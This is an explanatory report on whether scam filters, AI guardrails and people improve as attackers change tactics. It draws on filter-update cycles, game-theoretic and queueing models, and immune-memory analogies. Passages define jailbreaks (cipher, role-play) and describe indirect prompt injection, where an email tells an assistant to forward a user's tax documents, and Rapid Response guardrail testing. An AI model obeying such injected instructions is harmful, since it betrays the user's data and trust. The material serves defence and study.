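# Do defences learn from new manipulation tactics? Evidence on filters, AI models and people

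## What it means for a defence to learn from attacks

A manipulation tactic is a reusable way of getting a person or an AI system to do something they would otherwise refuse or avoid. Scam texts, fraudulent emails and false news stories target people, while specially written prompts target AI models. Defences include spam filters, the safety training of AI models, and people's own wariness. Attackers keep changing their tactics, so a defence that works this month may fail next month. Researchers in machine learning, computer security and psychology study whether exposure to new tactics makes a defence better, and what it gets better at.

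In April 2024, the FBI warned of texts demanding payment for unpaid road tolls, NBC Miami reported. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued its own warning in January 2025. The texts arrive unexpectedly and link to a page that asks for bank or card details, according to the government site Military Consumer. Suppose a phone company's scam filter lets the first toll texts through. Some customers forward them to 7726, a reporting number that helps phone companies spot and block similar messages, according to the FTC's *Top text scams of 2024* (2025). Engineers update the filter, and the toll texts stop arriving.

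Then the scammers reword the text. It now seems to come from a state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and demands payment of an "overdue traffic ticket", a version that Military Consumer described in July 2025. The pretext is new, but the text keeps the urgency, the link and the payment page. A further version, which the FTC described in April 2026, is a picture of a court notice with a QR code in place of the link, so a filter that reads only words and links has little to analyse. Another customer gets a text that just says "hello", the start of a "wrong number" scam in which the sender befriends the victim and steers them towards a bogus investment site. It contains no link, threat or demand, and nothing about the toll texts would help a filter catch it. A year after the update, the original toll text comes back. This is also realistic, as the Texas DMV's *TxDMV warns Texans about ongoing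 text scam* (2026) still listed toll violations among the scammers' pretexts.

The repair that followed the first toll texts is *ordinary adaptation*, the change a defence makes in response to one newly seen tactic. *Accumulated adaptation* is what a defence carries over from earlier tactics to later ones. If the toll repair also helps the filter catch the DMV text, or lets the engineers close the next gap with fewer examples, adaptation has accumulated. If every new scam does as much damage and takes as much effort to fix as the last, the company has only ordinary adaptation. Both terms are working definitions, not settled vocabulary. Immune memory is the obvious comparison, though how far it holds is a separate question.

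### Four questions

A defence that learns from an attack should at least stop the tactic used in that attack. A filter could pass a test of this by blocking exact copies of the reported texts, so a fair test uses new toll texts that played no part in the repair.

The DMV text and the "hello" text raise the question of *transfer*, which is whether the defence improves against tactics it has not yet met. Those tactics can range from close variants of known ones to unrelated families. They can also be new in different ways. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in commercial service and separates attacks that are new in form from attacks that are new in content. A familiar harmful request rewritten in classical Chinese is new in form. A request for help with illegal gambling, in ordinary words, is new in content if the filter was never trained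 on gambling. A filter's success against disguised requests is therefore weak evidence that it will catch requests about new subjects.

*Retention* means that a defence still catches the toll text when it returns. People forget, and a filter can lose an old skill when training on new examples overwrites what it learned from old ones, or when an engineer deletes a rule that has caught nothing for months.

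Whether a defence learns in time depends partly on its *response time*, the time from the first use of a tactic to a working defence against it. Suppose scammers send a given wording at a steady rate for 14 days and then drop it. A repair that takes 2 days covers the remaining 12 days, or 86% of the messages. A repair that takes 21 days covers none of them, so it helps only if it also works against the next wording or if the old one comes back.

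### Attacks on people and on AI models

The toll text is an example of *phishing*, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get money, personal information or access to a device. Phishing by text message is called "smishing", a term that Checkbook's *Don't Fall for Bogus 'Unpaid Toll' Text Messages* (2025) takes from the FBI.

A *jailbreak* is an input written to make an AI model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The user may, for example, write a forbidden request in cipher or present it as role-play. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides an instruction in material that the model will read, to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise a user's unread emails. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents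 to a stranger, and the assistant may obey it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this *indirect* prompt injection and uses *prompt injection* alone for a wider class, in which untrusted input of any kind is mixed with a trusted party's instructions.

### Thresholds, and why blocking everything is not learning

Most of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. When a classifier screens what goes into or comes out of an AI model, engineers call it a *guardrail*. A typical classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. In an example from Google's lesson for programmers, *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.75, meaning a 75% chance that it is spam. The email goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.7, but to the inbox if it is 0.8.

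Lowering the threshold therefore catches more scams without any learning. At a threshold of zero, the filter blocks every message, including every new scam, without having learned to tell a fake toll notice from a message from the customer's sister. A filter has learned when it scores scams higher and harmless messages lower than before.

Two numbers together show the difference. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. A *false positive* is a harmless message that the filter wrongly blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that suffer this. Here are some invented figures for the phone company, from a test with 100 fresh toll texts and 10,000 harmless messages, counting an attack as successful if the text reaches the customer:

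| Filter | Toll texts delivered | Attack success rate | Harmless texts blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60 | 60% | 50 | 0.5% |
| Same filter, lower threshold | 10 | 10% | 900 | 9% |
| Retrained filter | 10 | 10% | 50 | 0.5% |
| Filter that blocks everything | 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 100% |

On attack success alone, the lower threshold and the retraining look equally good. Only the retrained filter has got better at telling messages apart.

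Even small false-positive rates matter, because harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose the company handles 100,000 texts a day, of which 100 are toll scams. The retrained filter stops 90 scams and blocks about 500 harmless texts, so roughly 85% of what it blocks is harmless. With the lower threshold, the filter blocks about 9,000 harmless texts a day.

One way to test fairly whether a defence has learned is to hold its false-positive rate constant. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) do this for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. After retraining a guardrail on example attacks, they reset its threshold so that the system refuses harmless requests as often as it did before, and then count the successful attacks. They count attacks that use the same strategy as the examples separately from those that use an unseen variant, such as Morse code where the examples used a Caesar cipher.

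Measuring accumulated adaptation also requires a comparison with a copy of the filter that never had the repairs. Suppose that after ten repairs the filter catches 70 of 100 messages from an eleventh scam on first exposure. The repairs may have helped, or the eleventh scam may just be easy to spot. To find out, testers can run the same messages through the unrepaired copy at the same false-positive rate. If the copy catches 65, the ten repairs together added five percentage points.

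### The update cycle

Somebody first has to notice a failure, which is hard because a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic in the filter's own records. Sangfor, the security company whose guardrail Ming and colleagues describe, learns of failures from clients, staff who attack the product to test it, research papers and security forums. It also uses software to look for groups of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to find prompt injections before outsiders do.

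The next step is to confirm and label suspected attacks. An odd cluster of messages may be a new scam, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise. Ming and colleagues automate most of the rest of their cycle but leave this judgement to people, partly because an attacker could corrupt the filter by feeding false reports into the cycle. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the guardrails around Uber's AI assistants in *Persona Guardrail*. They treat a change in how much a filter blocks as a reason to investigate, and note that the error rate is unknown until someone has established which decisions were wrong.

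A handful of confirmed examples is rarely enough to train on, so engineers collect more or have a language model generate variants of the attack. They also need harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. For training on gambling, Sangfor's system pairs requests for help to gamble with legitimate questions on the same subject. The phone company would want genuine toll notices in its training set, or the filter may learn to treat any mention of a toll as fraud.

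The repair can be a rule or a round of retraining. A rule that blocks one web address takes minutes to write but stops working when the scammers register another. Retraining takes longer and may also work against other attacks, but it can weaken what the model has already learned. To limit that risk, Ming and colleagues start each round from the same base model and train it on the examples they have kept from every earlier round. Pal and colleagues mostly leave their classifier alone and instead edit the plain-language lists of permitted and forbidden requests it uses.

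Before release, the engineers test the new version on the new tactic, on old tactics and on harmless traffic. Ming and colleagues' system releases a new version if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below that of the version in service on any earlier threat. F1 is a score out of 100 that drops both when a filter misses attacks and when it blocks harmless messages. Because each new version is compared with the one it would replace, the score on an old threat could in principle fall by a few points every round without breaking the rule.

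The choice of test cases matters as much as the pass mark. Pal and colleagues test a change on different examples from those that prompted it, and they keep all variants from one attack campaign in the same group. Otherwise a defence could score well by memorising that campaign. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws lessons from deployed guardrails, warns that relying only on synthetic tests can produce a filter fitted to those tests, and recommends regular attacks by human testers.

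Some guardrails need rechecking even when no new tactic has appeared. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) considers a guardrail that reads the internal state of the AI model it protects. After the developer updates the model, the same prompt may get a different score against an unchanged threshold. A simple check is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many now reach the threshold.

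Companies can release a new filter gradually. Uber first runs a new policy in "shadow mode", which tests it on a sample of live traffic without blocking anything. Uber then turns on blocking for a limited share of traffic, and engineers restore the previous version if something goes wrong. These steps add to response time, because a filter that is still in testing doesn't protect customers.

What a defence gains over many rounds may lie outside the classifier, in an archive of old attacks, a set of tests or a practised team. Ming and colleagues' system, for example, stores the criteria it worked out for judging each kind of harm and reuses them if that kind returns. A company could therefore get faster at repairing its filter even if new attacks still fooled the filter as easily as before.

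### When the defence is a person

For a person, the cycle often fails at the first step because she doesn't realise she was deceived. A text about a small fake toll, for example, threatens a late fee. The victim pays, no late fee comes, and everything seems to be in order. If a thief uses her card number months later, she has no particular reason to connect it with the text. The victim of a "wrong number" scam usually finds out, but only after the money is gone. Institutions miss much of this too, because victims never report the vast majority of frauds, according to the FTC.

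Mistaken distrust is just as hard to see. Someone who deletes a genuine warning from their bank may never find out, and someone who deletes everything from unknown senders is treating those messages as a filter that blocks everything would. Nobody can test a person overnight on 10,000 harmless messages, or reset their judgement to what it was last month if a warning has made them too suspicious.

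Training programmes try to supply the missing steps. An employer can send staff a mock phishing email and immediately tell anyone who clicks what they missed. *Inoculation* warns people of a manipulation tactic before an attack and shows them a weakened example, so that they may recognise the real thing later. Either way, each person has to learn the lesson individually, whereas a filter update protects every customer on the network as soon as the company releases it.

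## Theory: when a learning defender can keep up

Every filter update gives scammers a reason to change their messages. Whether the defender gets better at stopping them over many rounds depends on how difficult or expensive each change is for the attacker, how much the defender learns from each failure, how quickly it makes repairs and how many tactics remain untried. Simple mathematical models exist for each of these factors. None fully describes a real filter, but they show which assumptions a claim of progress depends on.

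### A filter that anticipates the disguise

Most methods for training a classifier assume that tomorrow's messages will resemble today's, or will change for reasons unrelated to the filter. But spammers change their messages to get past the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) therefore models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer.

Their filter is of a common type called naive Bayes. In effect, it gives each word points, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ordinary mail, and blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. The spammer knows the points. Each change to a message has a cost and each delivered message has a value, so the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth.

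Suppose the toll text scores 5 and the filter blocks anything above 0. The words "thanks", "dinner" and "Tuesday" score −2 each, and each added word lowers the scammer's gain by 1 unit. Adding all three brings the score down to −1 and lowers the gain by 3 units. The scammer adds the words if a delivered text is worth 20 units, but not if it is worth only 2, so in that case the filter blocks the text.

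The filter responds by running the spammer's calculation backwards. The disguised text scores −1, and removing any one of the friendly words would push it back above the threshold, as would happen if someone had added just enough to get through. The filter finds all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities to get the probability that a spammer would send this message. The same reasoning lets some harmless mail through. If a message looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the lack of a disguise is evidence that the message is genuine.

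Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They assumed that getting a message delivered was worth adding or replacing up to 20 words to the spammer, or adding up to 200 characters where the penalty for changes depended on length.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the anticipating filter (of 481) |
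|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not applicable |
| Adding words at a fixed cost each | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with longer words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter wrongly blocked 2 harmless messages in each case and the anticipating filter blocked at most 1, so the improvement did not come from a lower threshold for blocking.

That result depended on generous assumptions. The filter was given the spammer's exact costs and methods, while the spammer took it for an ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly, but they also give efficient methods for learning enough about a simple filter to attack it. Assuming a less informed attacker therefore doesn't help the defender much. The defender still has to guess what each disguise costs the attacker,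 and a wrong guess means anticipating the wrong disguise.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, the filter's performance never settled but alternated between two levels. Spammers added innocent-looking words, and retraining made those words look suspicious. The spammers switched to other words, and after the next retraining the original words looked innocent again, so the spammers went back to them. The anticipating filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but each round of retraining used only the latest messages. In this report's terms, the filter kept adapting but accumulated very little. Keeping examples from earlier rounds, as Sangfor's system does, should make it harder for old words to become useful to spammers again. The drawback is that every word spammers have ever used becomes weaker evidence that a message is genuine.

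Dalvi and colleagues consider a simplified version of the game in which every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. They state a theorem that this version always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. They leave the general case open.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Online learning theory studies learners that update after each example. One of its basic results gives a defender a guarantee against any attacker if strict conditions hold.

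Suppose engineers list ten warning signs of a scam text, such as a link, a deadline or a demand for payment. They believe the right rule is to block any text that shows at least one sign from a certain subset of the ten, but they don't know which subset. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate rules. The *halving method* applies all the remaining rules to each message and goes with the majority result. Whenever the majority is wrong, the method discards every rule that gave the wrong answer.

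To prove this, suppose there are N candidate rules and one of them is always right. Each time the method makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules voted wrongly and are removed, so at most half remain. After M mistakes, at most N/2ᴹ rules remain. The correct rule is never removed, so at least one rule always remains. Hence N/2ᴹ ≥ 1, so M ≤ log₂ N. With 1,024 candidate rules, the filter makes at most 10 mistakes, counting both missed scams and wrongly blocked messages.

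The limit holds even if the attacker knows every rule and picks the worst possible message each time. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only one mistake to the limit, so a list of about a million rules (2²⁰) allows at most 20. The engineers can therefore start with a very broad list. This is the purest form of accumulated adaptation, because every mistake reduces the number that can follow.

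The guarantee weakens quickly when feedback is missing. Suppose customers report one mistake in 20, at random, and the filter learns only from those reports. It may need ten reports, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as 200. If scammers find a scam that victims never recognise, there is no limit on the number of mistakes. Late feedback also weakens the guarantee. If each correction arrives 1,000 messages after the mistake, a scammer can keep sending the successful text in the meantime, and ten mistakes can become 10,000.

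The correct rule may also be missing from the list. The "hello" text shows none of the ten signs, so all 1,024 rules let it through. When a victim reports it, the method discards them all and has no rules left. Another version halves the weight of a rule's vote after each error instead of discarding the rule. The filter follows the weighted majority, and each mistake it makes removes at least a quarter of the total weight. A rule that has made m mistakes still has 1/2ᵐ of its original weight, so the filter makes at most about 2.41 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes, where m is the number made by the best of the N rules on the list. If the best of 1,024 rules is wrong 50 times, the limit is 144. But if no rule on the list catches "hello" texts, each one that arrives increases m and therefore the limit.

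Finally, the right rule can change. A real toll operator might start texting payment links to its customers, and the halving method may already have discarded the rule that is now correct. Engineers who notice the change can restart with the full list, but the filter may then make up to ten more mistakes. That is tolerable once a year, but if the right rule changes every week, the filter may never finish learning.

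### Repair time and the backlog

The halving method limits the number of mistakes but not how long each weakness stays open. A queue is a better model for that. Suppose new working tactics appear at an average rate of λ per month, and each works for an average of D months before a repair reaches users. Over a long period of T months, λT tactics appear, and together they work for a total of λTD months. Dividing by T gives the average number of working tactics at any moment, λD. This result is Little's law. It requires the long-run averages to be stable, but the tactics need not arrive at regular intervals.

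If six tactics appear each month and each stays open for half a month, an average of 3 are open at any time. If each stays open for one day, the average is about 0.2.

An attacker needs only one open tactic, so the chance that none is open matters more than the average number open. If tactics appear at random and independently of one another, that chance is e^(−λD), which is about 5% when the average is 3 and about 82% when it is 0.2. An attacker who knows every tactic in circulation would therefore get in about 95% of the time against the slower defender and 18% against the faster one.

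D is the average response time, measured until users have the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, a freely available AI model. It was used to work out, from repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped, how to attack the versions people were still using. The computing cost about $1,000. Publishing a repair can therefore make the last part of D, before users receive the repair, the most dangerous.

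Repair time also depends on the workload. A team that can make five repairs a month, facing six new tactics a month, falls behind by one each month. It has a backlog of 12 after a year and 24 after two, with no limit. Capacity slightly above the arrival rate is still not comfortable, because tactics sometimes arrive in bunches. In the standard model of a single team with random arrivals and random repair times, D equals 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of repairs the team can make per month. This assumes that the team hears of each tactic at once. With six arrivals a month, the results are:

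| Repair capacity per month | Average time open | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 2 months | 12 |
| 7 | 1 month | 6 |
| 12 | 5 days | 1 |

A team can also protect itself by refusing new work. The maintainers of the data-transfer program curl accepted no reports of security flaws in July 2026, according to its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). This gives the team relief, but any flaw that would have been reported stays unfixed.

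Accumulated adaptation can help because practice may make repairs faster, which raises μ, and earlier repairs may stop some new tactics on first use, which lowers λ. Suppose that half of the new tactics now fail from the start against the team with a capacity of seven. Arrivals fall from six to three a month, and the average number open falls from 6 to 0.75. Moderate transfer can therefore have a large effect on a team close to its limit.

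### Can attackers run out of tactics?

A few repairs do little to make the next attack harder to find when many other attacks still work. Suppose an attacker tries ideas at random from a pool of 1,000, of which 20 work. Finding one takes 50 tries on average. After ten repairs, each blocking one working idea, it takes 100. If the pool instead holds a million ideas, of which 20,000 work, the search also takes 50 tries at first, but after ten repairs 19,990 working ideas remain and it still takes about 50.

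Depletion therefore requires a small supply that does not refill. If a product update creates ten new weaknesses for every ten repaired, the attacker's search does not get longer in either case. But transfer can make up for a large supply. If the 20,000 working ideas belong to 40 families of 500, and each repair closes a whole family, 20 repairs double the length of the search.

Security researchers have argued about the same point for software flaws since at least 2004. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether flaws are "dense or sparse". The answer matters because, as Geer explains in *The Undiscovered* (2015), fixing one flaw out of six is real progress, while fixing one out of six thousand has no detectable value. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for somebody to corner the market in them, according to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in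 Information Systems* (2023). Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones still helps a lot. The 2023 paper concludes that modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws. A blog post, *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016), takes a middle position. It argues that intensive work can clean up a single program, but that the world has too much code, and it changes too fast, for this to work everywhere.

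The early data favoured the pessimists. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if repairs made no difference there, they were unlikely to make one elsewhere.

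The study traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present when the study period began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the report dates estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been reported by the end of the period, which implies a total of about 129. But progress was slow, as the median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years.

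Geer suggests treating such data like a count of frogs in a pond. If a hunter catches 78 frogs and then 57 in two equally long hunts, and catches the same fraction of the frogs present each time, there were about 290 at the start. Applying the same arithmetic to OpenBSD's 58 and 28 gives about 112 original flaws, close to the figure of 129. But both estimates assume that people searched equally hard and equally well throughout, and Ozment and Schechter had no way to measure this. If researchers lost interest in the old code, reports would fall even if many flaws remained. Ozment and Schechter also had to count some bundles of repairs as single flaws, which may exaggerate the decline.

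The other 53 flaws in the study came from new code in later versions. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The number of known flaws per line of code generally fell in both programs, but the rate in newly written code rose and fell without lasting improvement. Developers were removing old mistakes but not reliably making fewer new ones. Shi and colleagues warned that the latest versions could look safer than they were, because nobody had yet found all their flaws.

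That effect soon proved large in Firefox. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 flaws in a single version, all found with Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Firefox received about 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. One of the flaws was 15 years old. The 2025 numbers were evidently low more because of the searchers' limits than because flaws were scarce.

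Mozilla nevertheless believes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had identified 81 more flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is fewer than the 271 Claude Mythos found, but Geer's method requires equal searches, and these used different models.

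The age of newly found flaws may be a better test. *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposes that if old flaws are running out, new reports should increasingly concern recent mistakes. In April 2026, the average age of curl's reported flaws had not begun to fall. In November, an automated scan by Anthropic reported 45 more suspected flaws, but the maintainers confirmed only five, all of low severity (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Serious flaws in curl may be becoming scarce while trivial ones remain plentiful, but it is too early to be confident, since Stenberg had announced a high-severity flaw only the month before the scan.

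Manipulation tactics are probably harder to eliminate than software flaws. A good repair removes a flaw completely, while a retrained filter may only make a tactic work less often. A scammer can also reword a message with almost no effort, but an attacker can't change the flaws in someone else's program.

### When both sides improve

In *Red Queen dynamics*, attackers and defenders both get better while the attack success rate stays level. Mozilla's account of browser security before 2026 fits this description, since it describes a contest that the industry had mostly fought "to a draw". The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country it takes all the running one can do to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973 for species that must keep evolving because their rivals do.

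A level success rate could also mean that nobody has learned anything. To see the difference, give the attacker a skill of a and the defence a strength of d, and suppose that an attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). When the two are equal, half of all attacks succeed. If both rise by one point a year, the success rate is still 50% next year. The change shows up only when testers mix the years:

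| | Last year's defence | This year's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacks | 50% | 27% |
| This year's attacks | 73% | 50% |

If neither side had improved, all four figures would be 50%. The table also shows what the defender gains by improving, because without those improvements attackers would now succeed 73% of the time, and 88% after another year.

The cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found would look different again, because some attacks from two rounds ago would work today. Testers therefore need attacks from several past periods, not only the most recent one. Experiments that train an attacker and a defender together can save every version of both and test them against each other directly.

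### What a defender would have to measure

The same defence can count as keeping up under one model but not under another. A company that repairs its defences within a day of every new tactic may have few weaknesses open at any time, even if the supply of tactics is endless. It is keeping up, but it will have to continue making repairs at the same pace for as long as the attacks last. The conditions below are therefore separate tests, and all of them require the false-positive rate to stay constant.

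| Model | Condition that favours the defender | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial classification | The cheapest successful disguise costs more than a successful attack is worth | Attackers' time, money and failed attempts per success, compared with their gains |
| Mistake limit | Most mistakes lead to prompt feedback, and some available rule is nearly always right and seldom changes | Share of mistakes reported, delay before correction, and the best rule's error rate on fresh messages |
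| Queue | Repair capacity exceeds arrivals, and λD is well below 1 | New working tactics per month, repairs possible per month, and time from first use until users have the repair |
| Depletion | Repairs remove usable tactics faster than new ones appear | Attempts needed to find a new working tactic, with equal skill and effort each time, and the age of newly found weaknesses |
| Red Queen | The defence improves faster than the attacks | Success rates of old and new attacks against old and new versions of the defence |

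## Theory: the comparison with immune memory

After each attack, a filter's engineers have to decide whether to store the exact message or a looser pattern, and how long to keep it. The immune system has a similar problem with infections, and biologists have built mathematical models of what it should remember. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also based defences on parts of the immune system, most recently defences against jailbreaks.

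### How the body learns from an infection

The adaptive immune system, the part that learns during a lifetime, depends on white blood cells called B cells and T cells. Each cell carries receptors that bind to molecules of a particular shape, which immunologists call *antigens*. In *Computer Immunology*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997) cite an estimate that the body must be able to detect as many as 10¹⁶ patterns, far more than it has genes. It does this by rearranging gene segments at random in each new cell, which produces an enormous variety of receptors before any infection.

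Some of these random receptors fit the body's own proteins. T cells therefore mature in an organ called the thymus, where those that bind to the body's proteins die. Only about 2% of the T cells that enter the thymus come out as working cells, although binding to the body's proteins accounts for only part of the loss.

When a virus enters the body, the few immune cells that happen to bind it start dividing. The B cells among them then go through *affinity maturation*, in which their descendants mutate and the ones that bind the virus best divide again. After several rounds, the binding can be up to 10,000 times stronger. Some descendants become plasma cells, which release antibodies against the current infection. Others become memory cells, which keep circulating after the infection ends.

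The immune system's first response to a virus takes one to two weeks (Schnaack and Nourmohammad, 2020, *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory*). If the virus returns, memory B cells start dividing one or two days before inexperienced cells would, and two to three times as many take part. Both kinds then multiply at about the same rate, so the benefit of memory is a head start, which the same paper puts at 1.5 to 5 days. Memory also gives some protection against close variants, because a receptor can bind antigens of similar shape. This *cross-reactivity* is the immune system's version of transfer.

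### Memory as a forecast

*How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2018) treats immune memory as a continually updated prediction of future infections. In their model, the ideal immune system keeps a count for each pathogen (a virus or other cause of disease). It adds one to that count at each infection, and between infections the counts drift back towards their starting values. The estimated chance that a pathogen comes next is its count divided by the sum of all counts. The higher the estimate, the more cells the body should devote to that pathogen.

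Suppose there are ten pathogens and each starts with a count of 0.1, so the estimate for each is 10%. After one infection with flu, the count for flu is 1.1 out of a total of 2, so its estimate rises to 55%. After a second infection soon afterwards, the count is 2.1 out of 3, and the estimate rises to 70%. The first infection multiplied the estimate by 5.5 and the second by less than 1.3.

Real immune responses follow this pattern. Mayer and colleagues compared their formula with data from people given a booster vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. Those who had few antibodies beforehand gained the most, and those who already had many gained none. The team also simulated a cruder rule that multiplied the matching cells by 30 after every infection. Memory of the most common pathogens soon filled much of the repertoire and left too little protection against everything else. A filter that trains equally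 on every customer report could fail in the same way, because a scam with 50,000 reports would far outweigh one with 50.

The benefit of memory depends mainly on the ratio of past infections to pathogens in circulation. When the two numbers are about equal, the expected harm from an infection has fallen by roughly half. The number of pathogens that could exist, which the paper puts at 100,000 to 10 million, matters much less. One of its simulations has 100,000 possible pathogens, about 25 in circulation and 40 encounters a year. By this rule, the expected harm would halve in under eight months. By the same reasoning, a phone company would need to see only a fair sample of the scams in use, not every possible scam.

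The model also gives a best rate of forgetting. Old evidence should count for less when pathogens change quickly or when new evidence arrives quickly. If encounters become four times as frequent, the ideal memory span eventually halves. A company that receives thousands of reports a day could therefore let old evidence fade sooner than a small company.

That advice is risky against scammers. In the model, pathogens come and go at random, regardless of what the immune system remembers. If attackers notice what a filter has forgotten, as the spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game, forgetting an old attack makes it more likely to return. The filter should then remember attacks for longer than the model implies.

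### Specific or broad memory

Schnaack and Nourmohammad ask how closely a memory should fit the pathogen that produced it. A receptor that binds one antigen very tightly tends to bind variants poorly, while a broader receptor binds more variants but none of them as well. In the main version of their model, binding strength is proportional to s × e^(−(sd)²), where s is how specific the receptor is and d is the distance between the current antigen and the original one. If the most specific receptor has s = 1, a receptor half as specific compares with it as follows:

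| Distance from the original antigen | Most specific receptor | Receptor half as specific |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The best strategy depends on how far the pathogen drifts from one infection to the next, measured as a percentage of the distance unit in the table. Up to about 20%, the immune system does best with the most specific memory it can make. Between about 20% and 60%, it does better with broader memory, which stays useful for several infections but protects less each time. Above 60%, it does best to ignore stored memory and mount a new response to every infection.

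Broad memory helps at such small steps because drift accumulates. In a random walk, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. With steps of 0.4, the virus is typically 0.8 away after four steps and 0.98 after six, by which point the broader receptor binds better.

The body can't know in advance how fast a new pathogen will change. When Schnaack and Nourmohammad simulated a mix of slow- and fast-changing pathogens, the best strategy was to store two kinds of memory, one close to maximum specificity and one about half as specific. The phone company could block the exact web address in the toll texts and also keep a looser pattern, such as an unexpected debt with a deadline and a way to pay. But the 20% and 60% thresholds can't be applied to scams, because there is no agreed way to measure how different two scams are.

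A few antibodies seem to escape the trade-off, since they bind strongly to many strains of a virus. Most of them target a part that the virus can hardly change without harming itself. Scammers can easily reword a toll text, but they need some way to collect the money. A filter that detects fraudulent payment pages may therefore stay useful for longer than one that detects wording, as long as it has access to the page.

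### When memory does harm

Memory cells sometimes respond to a changed strain quickly but weakly, and suppress a new response that would have worked better. Immunologists call this *original antigenic sin*, or imprinting, because the first strain a person meets shapes the response to later ones. Schnaack and Nourmohammad give the example of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, when some people who had caught related strains in childhood produced antibodies that mainly targeted the features the old and new viruses shared. In 2013–14 the virus mutated in those features, and middle-aged people with this memory were hit disproportionately hard. In the model, the remedy is to give memory less time to act alone before a new response begins.

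Something similar could happen to the phone company. Suppose its filter, trained on the original toll texts, blocks a third of the fake court notices with QR codes. Complaints stay low, so the engineers assume the old fix works on the new scam and never collect examples of it. If the filter had missed every notice, they might have fixed it properly within days.

Autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, is the counterpart of a false positive. The thymus reduces the risk by testing T cells on the body's own proteins before releasing them, much as engineers test a new filter on harmless messages. But a company's harmless traffic changes more than a body's proteins do. *Computer Immunology* describes a record of a printing program's normal behaviour that grew from 171 patterns to 354 during a four-month trial in everyday use. If the record had stayed at 171,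 a detector using it would have treated all the later patterns as suspicious.

### Artificial immune systems in the 1990s

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a way to detect altered files based on the thymus test. A program generates random strings of bits, discards any that match the protected files, and keeps the rest as detectors. Two strings match if they agree in enough consecutive positions. If a detector later matches something in the files, the files must have changed, possibly because of a virus. *Computer Immunology* reports that in one test, as few as ten detectors protected a set of 655 strings with almost complete reliability.

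The later paper applied the same idea to running programs. The team recorded the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to the operating system, then looked for sequences that were not in the record. The mail program sendmail had only 891 normal sequences of six requests each. During several common kinds of break-in, 1% to 20% of the sequences were new.

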